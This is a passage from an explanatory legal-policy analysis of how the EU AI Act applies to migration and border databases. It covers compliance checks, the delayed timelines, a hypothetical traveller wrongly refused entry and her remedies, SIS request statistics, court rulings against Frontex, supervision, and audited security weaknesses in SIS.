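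**Internal checks.** Before most high-risk migration tools enter service, their providers check for themselves whether the tools comply with the Act. Vavoula objects that this gives providers too much discretion. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to limit outside checks at first, except for biometrics, because professional certifiers mostly had experience with product safety.

The exception for biometrics qualifies her criticism. According to the European Commission, a border tool needs an outside assessment if it also counts as a system for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition or sorting people by sensitive traits. But the Act lets providers of biometric tools choose an internal check if they follow official technical standards. When a tool for immigration authorities needs an outside check, a public supervisor carries it out. For Frontex and eu-LISA, this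 is the European Data Protection Supervisor, which has already criticised Frontex.

Most high-risk tools will appear in a public EU database, but those for migration and policing go in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers and authorities can also leave some important details out of this section, such as the training data or a summary of the fundamental rights assessment.

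Vavoula argues that this treats migrants like criminal suspects and makes it harder for them to challenge decisions. There is a good argument for hiding details that would help smugglers avoid detection, but it does not justify hiding a tool's name, purpose and user. The German government has told parliament how often asylum officials use dialect recognition and how accurate it is, apparently without making the tool useless.

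Two trained people must normally separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers required this because a false match can have serious consequences. But EU or national law can waive the rule in migration, border control, asylum and policing where applying it would be disproportionate. The preamble refers to the "specificities" of these areas, and Vavoula complains that it never explains them.

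A waiver might make sense at a small border post with one officer on duty and a long queue, but it would be much harder to justify in an asylum office. Eurodac produced roughly 760 matches between countries a day across Europe in 2025. It is debatable whether the two-person rule covers people who knowingly put their fingers on a scanner, but a second check on that many matches would be feasible, and worthwhile for someone who could lose months to a false match.

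### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and some national authorities were not ready. The calendar is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk tools in migration, asylum and border control |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk tools intended for public authorities |
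| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in the large EU databases, if it was in service before 2 August 2027 |

Older tools must comply sooner if their design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. But the exemption covers every copy of a design, not just those already in use. If a company sells one copy of a document checker before that date, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. An authority could therefore buy a new copy in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply.

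The deadline for the EU databases did not change, according to the amended text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Vavoula finds a delay understandable while the EU is still linking the databases, but the cut-off date oddly gives systems already in use more time than new ones. The biometric matching service, in use since May 2025, already handles millions of people's faces and fingerprints and has until the end of 2030 to comply. An AI tool that first enters service with the revised VIS in 2028 would have to comply from the start.

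## Can a person who is wrongly flagged or refused get the error corrected?

The AI Act does little yet to help a person harmed by a wrong record. That person has to rely on older rights to see the data, have it corrected and appeal against the decision. Foreigners have these rights for every EU border database, but using them is difficult, mainly because one country is often responsible for the record and another for the decision.

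### A refusal in Warsaw

In a hypothetical case, a Serbian pharmacist flies from Belgrade to Warsaw for a long weekend. France has banned another woman with the same name and date of birth, and its SIS alert on the banned woman contains no photograph or fingerprints. A Polish border officer mistakes the pharmacist for the banned woman and refuses her entry.

Under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border checks, the officer must give her a written decision on a standard form, with the reason and information about appeals. The form has a box for an SIS alert but need not name the country that entered the alert. She can appeal, but the refusal stands while the appeal is pending, so she will be back in Belgrade before anyone reviews it. Polish law governs the appeal procedure, and she will probably need a lawyer who can write in Polish.

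She now has two records to deal with. France owns the SIS alert, and only France may change it. Poland owns the new EES record, which shows that guards refused her entry because of an alert.

| What she wants | Where she can ask | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| To overturn the refusal | The Polish appeal authority | Set by Polish law |
| To learn whether SIS holds an alert about her | Any country that uses SIS, which must let France comment before it discloses a French alert | One month, which the authority can extend by two |
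| To correct the refusal in the EES | Any country that uses the EES, though Poland is responsible for the entry | 45 days |
| To challenge a red link, if the identity detector ever creates one | Any country in the scheme, though the one that created the link must check it | 45 days, plus 15 if necessary |

The SIS request may not help her. French officials could reply, correctly, that they hold no alert about her. The right to correct data covers only a person's own data, and this alert concerns someone else. The alert is also lawful, so France has no reason to delete it.

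She needs France to add something to the alert that distinguishes the two women, such as the other woman's fingerprints. If the other woman had stolen her identity, a procedure would allow France to add the victim's details to the alert, with the victim's consent, so that officers could tell the two apart. But an accidental namesake has to rely on France's general duty to keep its alerts accurate.

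She can also sue in any country that uses SIS over an alert, and the other countries must enforce the final judgment. The rule is generous, but she would still have to find a lawyer and pay for the case from Belgrade.

If France improves the alert, every country that uses SIS will receive the new version, but the Polish refusal will stay in the EES. A successful appeal would entitle her to have Poland correct that record, and the software should then update the shared repository if her identity details change too. A correction does not reopen decisions already made elsewhere. Once ETIAS starts, it will search the EES for earlier refusals, so an uncorrected record from Warsaw could delay her application to visit Rome. If Italy refused her, she would have to appeal there, under Italian law.

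### Why everyone can blame someone else

France can argue that its alert was accurate and that the Polish officer should have checked more carefully. Poland can argue that officers are supposed to follow alerts, and that France supplied too little information to identify the right woman. The agency eu-LISA runs the central database but does not choose what countries enter, so it is at fault only if its system loses or mixes up the data.

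Frontex may have lent Poland the officer. In ETIAS, Frontex staff could wrongly confirm a hit, but a national unit would make the final decision. A contractor may have written faulty software, but its contract is with eu-LISA and not with the traveller.

The principle behind this division is sensible, since the country that entered an alert knows the case and should answer for it. But the pharmacist cannot tell which body made the mistake without seeing the logs. Forti adds that linked databases combine data from several sources, which can hide who entered the wrong information.

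Forti also argues that the two main ways to sue an EU agency are poorly suited to such errors. An action for annulment requires a binding decision, and much of what Frontex does, such as analysing risks or sharing surveillance data, is not one. An action for damages requires proof that the agency caused the harm, which is difficult when the software is opaque and several authorities worked together. The European Court of Human Rights can hear a complaint against Poland or France but not against Frontex, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

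### Secret reasons

Authorities may withhold SIS data to protect an investigation, public security or other people's rights. This is plainly justified for alerts that police use to track suspects' journeys without stopping them, because a smuggler who learned of one would change his route. Secrecy is harder to defend for an entry ban, because a traveller whom guards have turned away already knows that something is wrong.

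In some countries and for some kinds of data, people have to ask the data protection authority, rather than the police, to check their file. The authority may tell them only that it has done so. Lawyers call this indirect access. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian case that people must be able to challenge the authority's answer in court.

The Netherlands refused visas to two people because Hungary objected to one and Germany to the other. In 2020, the Court held that the Dutch authorities had to name the objecting country, give the ground for refusal and tell the applicants where to ask about remedies there. But Dutch judges could not decide whether the objection itself was justified, so the applicants had to challenge it in Hungary or Germany. Although the ruling concerned visas, the pharmacist has just as much need to know that France caused her refusal.

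### What happens to requests

SIS is the best-documented of the databases. The EDPB's *Annual Report of Schengen Information System Statistics provided by Member States* (2025) covers requests in 2023, and the EDPB's *Erratum to the 2023 Coordinated Supervision Committee Annual Report* (2025) corrects large mistakes in the Italian figures. With those corrections, the totals are:

| Request | Made to the authorities responsible for the data | Successful | Made to data protection authorities | Successful |
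|---|---|---|---|---|
| To see data | 45,488 | 28,289 | 912 | 514 |
| To correct data | 50 | 14 | 226 | None recorded |
| To delete data | 2,441 | 1,010 | 192 | 1 |

People also started 13 court cases and won four. Ireland, Poland and Spain sent no report, so these totals would not have included the pharmacist's difficulties in Warsaw.

According to the corrected report, authorities did not approve 32.5 per cent of access requests. This figure probably exaggerates how often they refused. It appears to be based on about 55,900 requests, because it includes a separate column for people who had no alert. That leaves roughly 18,150 unapproved requests, but the table gives no outcome for 10,589 of them, which came from Austria, Croatia and Romania.

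In the countries that listed requests by type of alert, authorities did not grant access in 6.7 per cent of cases under the law on border checks, which covers entry bans, and in 59.1 per cent of cases under the law on police alerts. The second figure is too high because it includes 409 Croatian requests with no recorded outcome and counts 123 Italians who saw part of their data as having been given no access. Leaving out Croatia and counting those Italians as having been given access lowers it to about 38 per cent. Secrecy therefore seems to be a much bigger obstacle for people with police alerts than for people under entry bans.

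Deletion depended heavily on the country. France deleted data in 905 of 1,044 cases. Belgium reported 93 deletions from 16 requests, which may be a clerical error, since it also granted access 93 times. The other countries together recorded 12 deletions from 1,381 requests. Some of them left the outcome blank, and some applicants probably asked a country that had not entered the alert and so could not delete it.

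There were only 50 requests for correction, more likely because few people discover an error or know what to do about it than because SIS contains few mistakes. Officials described data entry mistakes to FRA. The EDPB suggests that court cases are rare because they are expensive and many of the people concerned live outside the Schengen area, though national courts may also have failed to count them.

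Some applicants also contact the wrong authority. The EDPB's *Summary minutes of the 22nd meeting* (2026) record supervisors discussing how to count people who contact a data protection authority because they confuse direct and indirect access. In Italy, the 373 requests listed under the data protection authority had gone to the authority responsible for the data, with only a copy to the supervisor. Excluding those requests, supervisors obtained access for 141 of 539 people, or about a quarter.

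No comparable EU-wide count of outcomes appears to exist for VIS or Eurodac. The gap is most serious for Eurodac, because a wrong match can seriously harm an asylum seeker.

### Two judgments against Frontex

In two cases decided on 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice made it easier to sue Frontex. Neither case concerned a database, but as with the pharmacist, other people held the evidence the claimants needed.

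Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 with a group of 22 people. He says police confiscated their phones and forced them back to sea, and that a Frontex aircraft flew over several times. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed his claim because he could not prove conclusively that he had been there.

The Court of Justice overturned that decision. The CJEU's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025) explains that Hamoudi needed only prima facie evidence, meaning an account detailed and consistent enough for a court to investigate. His own statement and a press article were sufficient, and the General Court should then have obtained information from Frontex. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) also rejects Frontex's argument that nobody had notified it of the incident, because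 the agency has a duty to monitor fundamental rights.

The other case, *WS*, involved a Syrian couple and their four children. They reached Greece in October 2016 and said they wanted asylum, but a few days later Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye. They then fled to Iraq because they feared that Türkiye would send them back to Syria. The General Court had held that Frontex only provided technical support and could not be liable for the damage. According to the CJEU's *Joint return operations* (2025), Frontex had to verify that a written return decision existed for every passenger, and it can be liable alongside Greece for violations during the flight.

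*Time to ring the Bell* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) highlights another part of the *WS* judgment, on whether the family's move to Iraq broke the link between Frontex's conduct and the harm. The General Court had treated the move as the family's own free choice, much as it might treat a company's business risk. The Court of Justice held that judges must first ask whether the choice was reasonable in the circumstances, and that a reasonable choice does not automatically break the link.

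Neither case has yet led to compensation. The Court sent both back to the General Court, where they were still pending in November, according to *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (Salzano, 2026).

### Would the judgments help someone harmed by data?

Suppose ETIAS is running and Frontex staff wrongly confirm that the pharmacist is on the watchlist. To win damages from Frontex, she would have to prove that it committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused her real damage.

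Besides a rule about pushbacks, the *Hamoudi* judgment contains a general principle that the General Court must adapt the normal burden of proof if it makes a claim excessively difficult. This principle would help her because Frontex can see its logs and she cannot.

Frontex could reasonably argue that the pharmacist's case differs from Hamoudi's. The Court stressed that the victims of a pushback are highly vulnerable, that nobody records who they are and that police may take their phones, whereas the pharmacist would have a written refusal and a right to ask for her data. The judgment also made it easier to prove only that the incident happened and that Hamoudi was there. It did not presume that Frontex had broken the law or caused the harm. In a data case, a claimant would therefore most likely use the judgment to get a court to order an agency to produce logs it has refused to show.

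A third judgment, *Kočner v Europol* (March 2024), may matter more. The Court held that Europol and a member state can each owe the full compensation for unlawful data processing, so the victim need not prove which of them was at fault. In *WS*, an adviser to the Court drew on that case to suggest that Frontex could be liable even if a member state was liable for the same damage. The judges did not rule on joint liability because the family had raised it too late.

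Carlier and Frasca expect separate findings against each body in the current cases, perhaps after parallel proceedings in different courts. *Kočner* also relied on a rule in Europol's own law, so it may not apply to SIS or the EES. Lawmakers could add the same rule to the laws governing those systems. That would help the pharmacist more than an easier burden of proof, since she could claim the full amount from one body and leave it to recover a share from the others.

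### Who supervises the databases?

National data protection authorities supervise their own governments' use of the databases. The EDPS supervises eu-LISA, Frontex and the other EU bodies. Representatives of both meet in the Coordinated Supervision Committee, which took over coordinating the supervision of SIS in March 2023 and later of VIS. The pharmacist can complain free of charge to a supervisor, which can investigate and order a correction.

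The EDPS can reprimand an agency, as it did Frontex over its interview reports, or ban it from processing data. It can fine an agency only for disobeying an order, and by no more than €500,000 a year, about 0.14 per cent of eu-LISA's revenue in 2025. A ban is in theory a much stronger threat, but a supervisor would hesitate to shut down a database that border guards use every day.

National authorities have similar powers, though each country decides whether they may fine public bodies. In 2024 FRA reported that many of these authorities were short of money and staff. The EDPB adds that inspections found some countries had not set up indirect access properly. How well a complaint works may therefore depend on the country.

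### Security weaknesses in SIS

Supervisors also check whether the databases are secure, which individual travellers cannot do. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025) revealed a confidential 2024 EDPS audit. The auditors found thousands of weaknesses in SIS that they rated highly serious, and too many accounts with administrator access. There was no evidence that anyone had stolen data, and the European Commission said the same, according to Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025).

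Sopra Steria, the contractor that maintained the system, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems after eu-LISA reported them, according to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*. Its staff once suggested that some repairs would cost an extra €19,000. eu-LISA replied that the monthly maintenance fee of more than €500,000 should have covered them. Sopra Steria said it had followed the law and its contract.

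The auditors also criticised eu-LISA for not telling its own management board about the weaknesses and for relying too heavily on consultants, according to Agence Europe's *Schengen Information System thousands of cybersecurity flaws identified in 2024*. In its *2025 Year in Review*, eu-LISA gives an overall implementation rate of 98 per cent for audit recommendations, but this figure covers all its audits together, so it does not show whether eu-LISA has fixed the most serious SIS weaknesses.

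The EDPS could publish how many serious weaknesses remain unrepaired, and how long they have been open, without helping an attacker, though there are good reasons to keep the details secret. The people recorded in SIS learned of the problem from journalists, a year after the audit.
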